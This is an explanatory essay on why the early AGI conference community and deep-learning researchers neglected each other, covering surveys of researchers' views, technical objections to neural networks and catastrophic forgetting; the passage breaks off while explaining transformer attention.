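# Why deep-learning researchers and the earlier AGI conference community neglected each other

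## Who were the two communities, and what was each trying to do?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can learn and solve problems across many domains, much as people do. The largest AI companies now name it as their goal and pursue it with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on huge quantities of data. But the term spread from a much smaller group. About forty researchers met under that name in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and the community that grew from the meeting has held a conference every year since 2008. Its members worked mostly with formal logic, mathematical theories of rational action and designs for whole minds. In the same years, neural-network researchers, also a minority, were trying to get one learning method to work on tasks such as reading handwriting and recognising objects in photographs. According to the usual story, the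 two groups paid each other almost no attention.

### From thinking machines to separate problems

AI began with a general aim. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College working on what McCarthy named "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence that was described precisely enough. Bender (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that their list of topics included neural networks, alongside programming languages and computational complexity. Bender, a linguist and a critic of the term "artificial intelligence", regards it as marketing from the start, a label for problems that had little in common. Even on that reading, the proposal gave a founding document to people who later wanted to return to general intelligence.

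The early attempts at general AI did not reach their goals. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s, was meant to solve any problem that could be stated as a starting point, a goal and a set of permitted steps. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s aimed to build computers designed for reasoning. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel write that such failures made most researchers wary of large ambitions, so they turned to particular domains or single mental functions. Wang's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online guide that he still updates, dates this change to the 1970s and 1980s.

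Its typical product was the expert system. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) uses that name for programs that perform at an expert's level by drawing on an explicit store of knowledge. It contrasts them with an ordinary payroll program, which contains tax rules but cannot give tax advice until a programmer recodes it. An expert system was more flexible but still covered only one subject. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) calls such specialised software "performance programs", and the AGI community calls it narrow AI.

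Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard textbook, welcomed the change because researchers now built on existing theories and backed their claims with theorems or experiments. Wang and Goertzel quote them and grant the practical gains, but reply that the accumulating narrow results had brought no clear progress towards a general system. The disagreement depends largely on whether those results can be combined later. According to Wang and Goertzel, most AGI researchers thought that combining special-purpose systems would never be enough and that a general system needed its own design. Nilsson took a position in between, expecting general programs to use specialised ones as tools. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes present-day language models as calling on other software where they are weak. This is fairly close to what Nilsson expected.

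By the mid-2000s, some mainstream researchers also wanted to return to the field's original goal of general intelligence. In his 2005 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Ronald Brachman discussed how to make the field more than the sum of its parts. Most of the people who founded the AGI conferences came from outside the mainstream.

### How the AGI community formed

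The phrase "artificial general intelligence" was in use before the AGI community formed. Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technologies might upset the military balance. Gubrud meant machines that were at least as complex and fast as the human brain, could acquire and reason with general knowledge, and could be used in essentially any industrial or military role that would otherwise need a human mind. Ben Goertzel, who later popularized the phrase, learned of the paper only years afterwards.

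Goertzel had taken a doctorate in mathematics partly because the narrow AI of the 1980s didn't appeal to him. Around 2002, he and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were collecting chapters for a book by people who were trying to build general intelligence. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is real too. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he told Muehlhauser that he emailed friends for suggestions and that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The term "strong AI" was also in use. Goertzel objects to it in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* because it implied that all other AI was weak, which didn't fit the chess machine Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Peter Voss, who wrote one of the chapters, told Morhardt,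 an interviewer for Intel, that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the name together. These are recollections from years later, but they at least agree that Legg helped choose the name.

The resulting book, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, came out at the end of 2006. Springer lists the hardcover at 30 November 2006 and the e-book at 17 January 2007, with a 2007 copyright. Bibliographies tend to give 2007, while Goertzel has given both 2005 and 2006. Most of the text was three or four years old when the book came out. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin named a body of work that they said had no name, and distinguished it from ordinary AI by its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence in the short term. The contributors included Marcus Hutter, Eliezer Yudkowsky and, with two chapters, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was also a leading neural-network researcher.

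The first meeting came about partly because Goertzel needed money. In 2005 he began working with Bruce Klein, a futurist mainly interested in human immortality, and asked him to find investors for his AGI research. Klein found few, so the two decided to raise the profile of the subject first. Klein handled the logistics, and both men paid the bills so that attendance could be free. Goertzel invited researchers from his own fairly small circle, so some people may have been absent only because he didn't know them. Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the volume of contributions from the workshop, dates it to 20 and 21 May 2006.

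The first full conference followed on 1 to 3 March 2008 at the University of Memphis. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, edited the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence 2008*, with Goertzel and Franklin. Wang and colleagues' online list has 49 accepted papers. Wang launched the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in 2009, and the AGI Society, which now runs the conferences and the journal, registered as a nonprofit in Delaware in 2011. Goertzel wanted the conferences to be open to any approach that aimed at general intelligence. He told Muehlhauser that earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one particular approach.

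The drawback of this openness was that forty people who agreed on studying intelligence as a whole did not agree on what it was or how to build it. Wang says the community has still not converged on either. Its members also meant something more modest by "general" than critics supposed. Wang and Goertzel claimed only that an AGI could in principle learn to solve any problem, given the right experience, not that it would solve every problem.

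### What its members built

Wang's own system is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, a program that can revise any of its beliefs. Wang designed it to work with too little knowledge and too little time, which he considers normal for any mind. The program draws conclusions from its experience in small logical steps and combines these steps into larger behaviour, so learning and planning are both forms of reasoning. Wang builds NARS in stages. At each stage, he extends the logic with a richer language and more rules of inference, then adjusts the memory and control to match.

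Goertzel, by contrast, combined several methods. His Novamente system used a probabilistic logic, evolutionary search for new programs, and a scheme for dividing attention among tasks. *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* describes an experiment in which the Novamente team taught the system to play "fetch" in a simulated 3D world by giving it repeated partial rewards. They ran the logic with only a simple pattern-finder to see what the logic could do alone, so the test provided little evidence about the combination of methods, which was the point of the design. Another chapter covers how the parts would cooperate, but it explicitly describes intended behaviour. OpenCog, Novamente's successor, is a shared software framework for such work. Goertzel's team used it to control virtual characters and began trying it on a small humanoid robot. They hypothesized that the full design would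 reach human-level intelligence once it was running on a large enough network of computers.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It combines decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. In decision theory, an agent that knows how likely each outcome is should choose the action with the highest expected reward. Solomonoff's theory supplies the likelihoods when the agent does not know them. It takes every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter explanations count for more. AIXI then picks the actions with the highest expected total reward under this weighted mixture. No computer can run AIXI, because the mixture ranges over all possible programs. Hutter also described a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length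 *l* and running time *t*, and showed that it outperforms any other agent within those limits. Its computing time grows in proportion to *t* × 2^*l*, so it is still unusable in practice.

Soar is older than the AGI community and came from the academic mainstream. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began it in the early 1980s as a cognitive architecture, a design for a whole mind with parts for memory, reasoning and action. Its long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. When the rules do not settle what to do next, the program creates a subgoal, works on it, and stores the answer as a new rule, a process its designers call chunking. For years they used only one learning mechanism and one kind of long-term memory, but they later added reinforcement learning and separate memories for facts and events. Rosenbloom became a regular at the AGI conferences. Stan Franklin, who co-edited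 the proceedings of the Memphis conference, had a comparable architecture, LIDA.

### How a neural network learns

In all these systems except AIXI, the designers decided in some detail how the machine would represent what it knew. Neural-network researchers leave most of that to training. A network consists of simple units in layers, and each unit turns the numbers it receives into one number that it passes on:

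y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the strengths, or weights, of the connections, and f is a simple fixed function. To read a handwritten digit, the first layer takes in the brightness of every pixel and the last gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training consists of showing the network an image, measuring the error E between its answer and the right one, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

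new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

The gradient, ∂E/∂w, is the rate at which the error changes as that one weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. After training on enough examples, the network can recognize digits that were not among them.

Weights in the middle layers are the difficult ones, because they affect the answer only through the units after them. Backpropagation solves this by working backward from the output. For a weight that feeds a unit h, the chain rule of calculus gives ∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂h × ∂h/∂w. The second factor is easy to compute, and the first follows from the next layer's gradients, which have already been computed. A single backward pass therefore gives every gradient in the network. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular in 1986, though Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* notes that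 they were not the first to find it.

According to Dr. Dobb's Journal (2007), this tradition, known as connectionism, competed throughout the field's history with symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols by rules. Connectionism's fortunes rose after 1986 and fell again in the later 1990s, when networks failed on larger and more complex images. A few people carried on, including Hinton at the University of Toronto. Yann LeCun, who had spent a year there, moved to Bell Labs and built networks that at one point read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. In Montreal, Yoshua Bengio trained networks to predict the next word of a text, the task that underlies today's large language models. Schmidhuber, working in Switzerland, and Sepp Hochreiter had devised a network that could retain information over long sequences.

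### What AlexNet showed

The turning point came in an annual competition that Fei-Fei Li ran from 2010. Her group at Princeton and then Stanford had assembled ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, and the competition used a subset of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. The winners in the first two years used support vector machines, then the fashionable method, and the second barely improved on the first. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, soon known as AlexNet. Its five best guesses included the right label for 85 per cent of the test images, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner.

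Little in AlexNet's design was new. LeCun had described a network with seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights in 1998, and AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights. Krizhevsky and Sutskever could train a network a thousand times larger because they had ImageNet and two Nvidia graphics chips, which could run programs other than graphics through CUDA, a platform Nvidia had announced in 2006. The result was strong evidence that the old method had lacked data and computing power more than ideas. It was not evidence about general intelligence, because AlexNet sorted photographs into categories, which the AGI community calls narrow AI.

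Both communities ended up using the term "AGI". Deep learning spread from images to text, and Wang complains that after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many people came to treat AGI and large language models as the same thing. This is partly because "general" has several senses. If an AGI is a system that can solve whatever people can solve, language models look like the right path. Wang's NARS fits a different sense, in which a system can try any problem it can represent, however well or badly it does. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind researchers, including Legg, published a paper in March 2026 on how to measure AGI. That September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared the model's results with the tests that researchers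 had proposed over the decades, and noted that neither Brockman nor Huang, who had made a similar claim, had defined AGI.

| Year | AGI conference community | Neural networks and deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | Goertzel and Pennachin gather chapters for a book; Legg suggests the title | Bengio's group publishes a network that predicts the next word |
| 2006 | Workshop in Bethesda in May; the book appears in November | Nvidia announces CUDA |
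| 2008 | First AGI conference, in Memphis | Many researchers now prefer support vector machines |
| 2009 | The journal begins | Li's group releases ImageNet; Hinton's group trains a speech network on Nvidia chips |
| 2011 | The AGI Society registers as a nonprofit | A support vector machine wins the ImageNet contest again |
| 2012 | Wang and Goertzel publish a book on the theory of AGI | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest |
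| 2022 | The conference meets in Seattle | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2026 | The AGI Society compares GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of AGI | DeepMind researchers propose how to measure AGI; OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

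## Were AGI conference researchers really sceptical of neural networks before 2012?

Calling the AGI conference researchers sceptical of neural networks could mean that they rejected networks outright, or that they thought networks useful but unable to produce general intelligence without other methods. It could also mean that they had no strong view of networks in general but overlooked deep learning, which was about to succeed. These claims need different evidence, because a researcher who wanted to combine a network with a logic engine had not rejected networks, and a conference could accept neural network papers without including the important ones.

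### Did they reject neural networks?

The sharpest criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written a chapter of the first AGI book and worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superhuman AI. In a 2008 blog post, "Logical or Connectionist AI?", he complained that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years and that people still presented them as the bold new alternative to logic. He attributed their reputation for novelty to successful marketing. But he was mostly criticising the way people talked about networks. He wrote that he drew no particular conclusion from the 30 years of failure, and he gave examples of networks that worked.

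Yudkowsky objected to neural networks themselves in his chapter of the book. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter by Pennachin and Goertzel, summarises his objection. A digital mind could have advantages that a brain lacks, such as observing its own state fully and rewriting its own workings. Yudkowsky thought that designs too close to the brain, including neural networks, might be unable to use those advantages. This is closer to rejecting neural networks than anything in the blog post, but other contributors to the same book were building their systems out of them.

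Pennachin and Goertzel sorted work on AGI into eight approaches, one of which was neural. They thought the neural approach had produced fewer direct attempts at general intelligence than symbolic AI had. Still, they found Stephen Grossberg's models of particular brain functions encouraging, and suggested that someone could use them as building blocks for a complete AGI. Three of the book's contributors worked on neural networks. Peter Voss ran several learning methods on one shared network. Hugo de Garis wanted to evolve many small networks and join them into a whole mind. Vladimir Red'ko simulated populations of simple creatures, each guided by its own small network.

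The book had no representative of traditional logic-based AI, as its editors remarked. They thought classical logic unsuited to a central role in a general system, partly because it had no natural way of dealing with uncertainty. They also criticised Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, because they considered that kind of knowledge far too shallow for a mind. Wang's NARS and the editors' own Novamente did use logic, but it was a logic of uncertain statements that the system learned from experience. The editors thought a rule of this kind was not so different from the rule by which a unit in a neural network passes on its activity. If the community's founders rejected anything, they rejected hand-coded symbolic AI as much as neural networks.

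De Garis's plan grew into the China-Brain Project. He presented it at the first conference, and a progress report co-written by Goertzel appears in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (2009)*. The team had four years and 10.5 million yuan to build an artificial brain from 10,000 to 50,000 neural network modules. Reprogrammable chips would evolve each module quickly, and the team would then load the modules one by one into an ordinary computer and connect them. The project was a large investment in neural networks, but it developed them through simulated evolution rather than the backpropagation that Hinton and LeCun used.

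Published systems show only what a few energetic people were doing, but two surveys recorded the opinions of ordinary participants. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the larger one in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They sent an online questionnaire to four groups. One was the 111 people at the AGI conference in Oxford in December 2012 and a small companion meeting on the risks of AGI, of whom 72 replied. Another was the 100 most cited living authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. The other two were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and members of the Greek association for AI. There were 170 responses in total.

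Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and let them tick as many as they liked. Across all four groups, 39.6 per cent ticked artificial neural networks. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 per cent, integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience got 42 per cent each, and logic-based systems got 21.3 per cent.

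Müller and Bostrom did not publish a separate neural-network figure for each group, but they found no significant differences between groups except on whole brain emulation, which means copying the structure of a brain into software. The AGI participants supplied 72 of the 170 responses. If none of them had ticked neural networks, about two thirds of the other respondents would have had to do so to produce the overall figure, and a gap that large would have been hard to miss. The poll is therefore good evidence that the AGI group did not reject neural networks outright, but much weaker evidence that the groups agreed. With 72 AGI participants and only 29 of the most cited authors, chance alone could account for a difference of around 20 percentage points, so the AGI group may have been noticeably cooler or warmer towards networks.

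Müller and Bostrom also sent out the AGI questionnaires a couple of months after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, about ten days after the Oxford meeting, so some respondents may have raised their opinion of neural networks that autumn. Respondents had to choose from a list of approaches that Müller and Bostrom called an eclectic mix. Its main purpose was to get people thinking about what such a machine would require before they guessed at a date. Respondents could tick any approach they thought might contribute a lot, even if they had no intention of working on it.

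Forty-six per cent of the AGI group selected whole brain emulation as an approach that might be among the most useful, and none of the most cited authors did. Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which was hosting the conference, had published a study of the idea, so the conference may have attracted people who already liked it. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI researchers were logicians with no interest in brains.

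### Did they think neural networks were not enough?

The earlier survey is closer to the period in question and bears more directly on this claim. In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the second AGI conference (AGI-09). According to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the results, eleven respondents were academics, six of them doctoral students. Most of the others worked in companies or independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

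One question was about what kind of software the first AGIs would use. The options were neural networks, probability theory, logic for uncertain knowledge, evolutionary methods, a large store of hand-written knowledge, mathematical theory, nonlinear dynamics, and an integrative design that combined several of these. No single technique had strong support from more than a few people. Probability theory had what Goertzel and colleagues call the largest plurality, but respondents strongly agreed that integrating a wide range of approaches was better than relying on one. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal article on the survey, also reports a majority for integration.

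Goertzel and colleagues give no figure for neural networks in their summary. No technique had more than a few strong backers, so networks can't have had many, but neither can logic, supposedly the community's favourite. A respondent could reasonably have chosen the integrative design while believing that a neural network would do nine tenths of the work, with some planning or memory added, or while seeing no use for networks at all. The answers show a lack of faith in any one method, but not what respondents thought of each technique.

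There are other reasons to treat the 2009 survey with caution. Müller and Bostrom note that respondents answered on paper and were not anonymous. One of the people asking was Ben Goertzel, who organised the conferences and was the community's best-known advocate of integrative design, so a few respondents may have answered out of politeness. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a review by a group that studies forecasts about AI, adds that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon human-level AI will come. That optimism affects predicted dates more than views on methods, but 21 such volunteers are weak evidence about a whole community.

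Their comments on money support the same conclusion as their answers on method, though. Asked what 100 billion dollars a year would do for AGI research, most did not expect a big effect. Several wanted modest sums spread over groups with different approaches, and several recalled that well-funded projects built around a single paradigm had failed before, including Japan's logic-based Fifth Generation project. These respondents had learned to distrust large bets on one idea, and would have been as wary of one on neural networks as of one on reasoning machines.

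Some participants argued in print against relying on neural networks alone. Wang had published a technical critique of them as a route to AGI in 2006. At AGI-09, Pascal Hitzler and Kai-Uwe Kühnberger argued that combining neural and symbolic methods was central to AGI. They thought that nobody yet understood how symbolic thinking could emerge from neural systems, and that the networks of the day were nowhere near able to represent and manipulate symbolic knowledge at the level AGI would need. They still wanted AGI systems to include networks. Hitzler was part of the conference community and co-edited that year's proceedings.

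Goertzel tried to build such a combination with DeSTIN, a deep-learning architecture for vision developed by Itamar Arel and colleagues at the University of Tennessee. Arel had belonged to the conference from the start, and had co-written a paper on reinforcement learning for the 2008 meeting under the name Elhanany. DeSTIN is a hierarchy of identical nodes. Each bottom node receives a small patch of the image, learns which patterns tend to appear there and in what order, and passes its current estimate up to a node that covers a larger area. The higher nodes do the same with the estimates they receive, and send back predictions that help the lower nodes interpret their input.

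In a short paper for the 2011 conference, Goertzel proposed connecting a deep-learning vision system of this sort to the symbolic part of OpenCog. The network would attach a degree of confidence to its estimates, and symbolic reasoning could then raise or lower that confidence. A year later he presented a more detailed design for joining DeSTIN to OpenCog. Both papers came from the community's most prominent project, and both used deep learning for perception and other components for most of the thinking. This division roughly matched the attitude of the 2009 respondents.

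### Did they overlook deep learning?

If the AGI researchers noticed deep learning, their proceedings should contain some trace of it. Of the 225 papers listed for the five AGI conferences from the first in 2008 to the end of 2012, nine (4 per cent) have titles that mention neural networks or models, neural-symbolic systems, deep networks or deep learning, or reservoir computing, in which only the output connections of a looping network are trained. The total includes 49 papers from the first conference, listed in *AGI 2008* on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. The rest come from the publisher's lists for the next two conferences and dblp's for the two after that.

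| Conference | Papers | Neural by title | Authors and subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, Memphis | 49 | 1 | De Garis and colleagues on evolved network modules |
| 2009, Arlington | 46 | 1 | Hitzler and Kühnberger on neural-symbolic integration |
| 2010, Lugano | 41 | 1 | Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber on finding the simplest adequate network |
| 2011, Mountain View | 51 | 5 | Monner and Reggia on language and vision; Schmidhuber and colleagues on fast deep networks; Lőrincz on a brain-inspired model; Goertzel on deep learning and symbols; Szary and colleagues on reservoir computing |
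| 2012, Oxford | 38 | 1 | Strannegård and colleagues on transparent neural networks |

Titles are a crude guide. The rule leaves out the 2009 report on the China-Brain Project, whose title does not mention networks, and a 2009 paper by András Lőrincz on a recurrent network. It also leaves out Goertzel's 2012 design for DeSTIN and two papers by Tsvi Achler and Eyal Amir. Adding these five would bring the total to 14 of the 225 papers, or about 6 per cent, and reading them all would no doubt turn up more. A title about neural networks also does not imply approval of mainstream neural-network research. The count includes Hitzler and Kühnberger's paper, in which they argued that networks needed symbols.

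An AGI conference researcher could work on neural networks and still doubt the method behind deep learning, as Achler and Amir did. At the 2008 conference they presented "input feedback networks", which relied on the structure of the network to classify things. The following year they criticised the assumption, common in both neuroscience and AI, that the brain recognises things through connections optimised by gradual learning. They called this assumption an elegant mathematical trap. Deep learning, which was soon to prevail, works by this kind of gradual optimisation.

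The 4 per cent also looks like weaker evidence of scepticism when compared with the figures for other subjects. At least 17 of the 225 titles contain the word "logic" or "reasoning", which is nearly twice the number of neural ones but still under a tenth of the total. Much of the programme dealt with cognitive architectures, the theory of ideal agents, the evaluation of intelligence or the safety of future systems. In *CFP*, the call for papers for the first conference, Klein (2007) listed connectionist work among the approaches that were welcome. Either few people submitted such work or little of it was accepted, and the proceedings don't show which.

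The most important exception was Schmidhuber. He gave a keynote at AGI-09 (Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter, 2009, *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*), hosted the 2010 conference in Lugano (announced in Logic List, *3rd Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*), and edited the 2011 proceedings with Kristinn Thórisson and Moshe Looks. Few neural-network researchers of his standing were as involved. But most of his papers there were not mainly about neural networks. He co-authored four papers in the *Proceedings of the 3d Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (2010)*, six in dblp's *AGI 2011* and one in dblp's *AGI 2012*, and only two of these 11 refer to neural networks in their titles. Several of the others are about searching for programs that solve a given problem, or about rewards that would make a machine curious, which are subjects closer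 to Hutter's theory of ideal agents than to image recognition.

In one of the two neural papers, *On Fast Deep Nets for AGI Vision*, Schmidhuber, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) told the August conference that their deep and recurrent networks had taken first place on visual benchmarks for traffic signs, handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, and in several handwriting competitions. They credited much of this success to faster hardware and argued that no AGI could be general without vision. They cited LeCun and Bengio's work on document recognition and the master's thesis of Alex Krizhevsky, who would win the ImageNet contest the following year.

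So more than a year before AlexNet, people at the AGI conference could hear from the researchers responsible that deep networks on fast hardware were beating older methods. The paper is only four pages long and seems to have had little effect on the programme. In 2012 the number of neural-network titles fell back from five to one. Most of the audience presumably regarded the results as narrow AI, correctly by their own definition, since recognising a traffic sign is a single task.

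The technology writer Gil Press makes a stronger accusation. He says the first AGI book completely ignored the approach that took over AI in 2012, along with Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, whom he calls the real fringe of the field at the time. He is right about the three researchers, at least in the opening chapter, where Pennachin and Goertzel set out to survey the main approaches to AGI. None of the 60 works in the chapter's reference list is by any of the three. But he is wrong that the book ignored the approach, because it included several neural approaches. The chapter's reference list even includes a 1988 paper by Paul Werbos on a generalised form of backpropagation, the method used to train AlexNet.

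Press also judges the book by what readers knew later. Most of its text was written well before 2006, when Hinton published his influential method for training deep networks one layer at a time, and "deep learning" was not yet a common term. The editors could hardly have surveyed a movement that had barely begun. They could have discussed LeCun's networks for reading cheques, which were well known by then, but most likely left them out because the book was about attempts to build a whole mind rather than systems for a single task.

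That explanation doesn't apply to the conferences from 2008 to 2012, because the work was in print by then. Even so, none of the three appears as an author in their proceedings. The neural network research that reached the AGI conference came from Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, Arel's group in Tennessee and a few others with their own projects.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the usual story. Before 2012, AGI conference researchers occasionally used neural networks, and those who answered the 2009 survey mostly expected general intelligence to come from several methods working together. Some of them knew that deep networks had begun to win computer vision contests. Hardly any seem to have thought that one way of training such networks, with enough data and computing power, would become the main approach to building general intelligence. There is no good evidence that the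 most cited AI authors of the time thought more highly of neural networks than the AGI conference researchers did.

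## What were the technical reasons for doubt, and how have they fared?

Pei Wang, the designer of NARS, made the fullest technical case against relying on neural networks for AGI in a six-page paper, *Artificial General Intelligence and Classical Neural Network*. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he presented it at a granular computing conference in Atlanta in May 2006, the same month as the Bethesda workshop. That was six years before AlexNet and eleven before Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, so later events are a fair test of his objections.

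### Wang's objections

Wang called a network classical if it had a fixed set of units joined by weighted connections, turned a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, and learned by adjusting the weights. Most networks trained by backpropagation fit this description. He acknowledged that classical networks could learn from examples instead of relying on hand-written rules, tolerate noisy input, and handle new cases that resembled old ones. But he doubted that these abilities were enough for a system that had to work in many domains with limited knowledge and time.

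A classical network has a fixed input space. If it has 20 input units, every case has to be a list of 20 numbers, and each position in the list must always have the same meaning. A hospital could build a network that takes a patient's age, temperature and blood pressure, but that network would have no input for a remark about the patient's recent trip abroad. The designers of a general system can't list in advance every feature that will matter.

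A list of numbers is also an awkward way to store structured knowledge, such as the fact that a wheel is part of a car or that one event caused another. A network can easily learn that two things are associated, but it is harder to see how it would distinguish the many ways they can be related, or build complex ideas out of simple ones.

A network spreads what it has learned over all its weights, so it can't easily use only the part that bears on the problem at hand, as a system with a lot of knowledge and little time needs to do. This also makes its answers hard to explain. NARS can list the beliefs from which it drew a conclusion, whereas a network's answer comes from thousands of multiplications and additions that mean little individually.

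Wang's other objections were about learning. Engineers usually trained a network on a complete set of examples, over many passes, before using it. A general system has to add new knowledge to old as it arrives, and sometimes it has to learn from a single event in real time. Training also treats intelligence as a single function from inputs to outputs, with one right output for each input. A general system might properly answer the same question differently on different days, because it has learned something in between or has less time to think.

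Wang did not claim that no network could ever meet these demands. He left them as a challenge for future research on neural networks.

### The older argument about structure

The complaint about structure was nearly twenty years old by then. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* gave it its best-known form in 1988, when backpropagation was winning many psychologists over to connectionism. They started from the fact that any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas a tourist who has memorised a phrase book might know only one of the two. They called this systematicity. They thought it held for thoughts as well as sentences, and were prepared to bet that it held for most animals too. For example, they thought an animal that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could surely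 also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

They explained this by arguing that sentences and thoughts have parts. Someone who knows the words and the sentence pattern can produce both sentences about John, as long as each word contributes roughly the same meaning to both, a condition called compositionality. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind stores thoughts as structured expressions and works on them according to their structure, much as a rule of logic takes any statement of the form "A and B" and yields "A".

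They argued that connectionist networks had no such parts. In one scheme Hinton had proposed, a network would represent the thought that John loves the girl by switching on three units: one for John as the lover, one for loving, and one for the girl as the loved. The thought that the girl loves John needs a different unit, for John as the loved. The two John units have no more in common than any other pair, so the network could represent one thought and be unable to represent the other. Engineers could train it on both, but then the systematicity would come from their choice of examples and not from the network's design.

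Fodor and Pylyshyn also had an argument about memory. People who lose track of a long sentence can often follow it with pencil and paper, which suggests that their knowledge of grammar has no built-in limit on length. Similarly, a conventional computer can run the same program with more memory. But adding units to a network changes its connections, and so changes the machine. They allowed that a brain might use a network to carry out the operations of a symbolic mind. In that case connectionism would describe the mind's hardware and leave the classical theory of thinking in place.

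Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument depended on the false assumption that connectionists had given up on structured representations. Several connectionists had tried to build such representations into networks. If that was possible, experiments would have to determine how much structure a network could learn.

Wang shared the complaint about structure but not the classical theory behind it. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain the human mind, and they needed a word's meaning to stay roughly constant from one sentence to the next, whereas in NARS a concept's meaning shifts as the system gains experience. Fodor and Pylyshyn also remarked that nobody had a logic of evidence, as opposed to a logic of certain truths. NARS is an attempt to supply one, since every belief in it carries a measure of the evidence for it. Half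 of Wang's objections concerned learning over time, which hand-coded symbolic systems mostly did badly too.

### Why new training overwrites old

The difficulty with incremental learning is usually called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on something new loses what it learned earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 after teaching a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. The network lost the old sums as it learned the new ones.

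A network with a single weight is enough to show the mechanism. Its answer is y = w × x, and its error is the squared difference between that answer and the right one. In task A, the input is 1 and the right answer is 2. In task B, the input is −1 and the right answer is 1. Training moves w against the gradient, as described earlier, with a step size η of 0.25.

| Stage | w | Error on A | Error on B |
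|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| After training on A | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| After one further step, on B | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| After training on B to the end | −1 | 9 | 0 |

On task A, each step halves the distance between w and 2, so the error soon falls to nearly zero. When training on B begins, the gradient at w = 2 is 6, so the first step moves w from 2 to 0.5 and raises the error on A from 0 to 2.25. By the time the network has learned B, its error on A is 9, which is higher than before any training. The rule contains no term for A, so it doesn't move the weight back toward 2.

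The example is a little unfair, because one weight could never have served both tasks. But the same thing happens when a solution to both exists. Suppose a network has two weights and two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has inputs 1 and 1 and the right answer 2, and training from zero makes both weights 1. Task B has inputs 1 and 0 and the right answer 3. Because the second input is 0, training on B changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The network now answers 4 on task A instead of 2. Training that alternated between A and B would have found w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which solve both tasks.

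### From fixed inputs to mathematical proofs

Language models still have a fixed input space, but it is less restrictive. Their designers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and give each token its own list of numbers. They convert pictures and sound into similar lists. The input is as standardised as Wang said, but people can describe almost any situation in words, so a user can add the remark about the patient's trip abroad as another sentence. An unfamiliar kind of sensor would be harder to accommodate, because engineers would normally have to train the network on its signals first.

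The transformer also gave networks a better way to handle structure. For each token i, it calculates a score s for the relevance of every token j that it can use, and turns the scores into proportions:

share of token j = exp(sᵢⱼ) ÷ the sum of exp(sᵢₖ) over all usable tokens k

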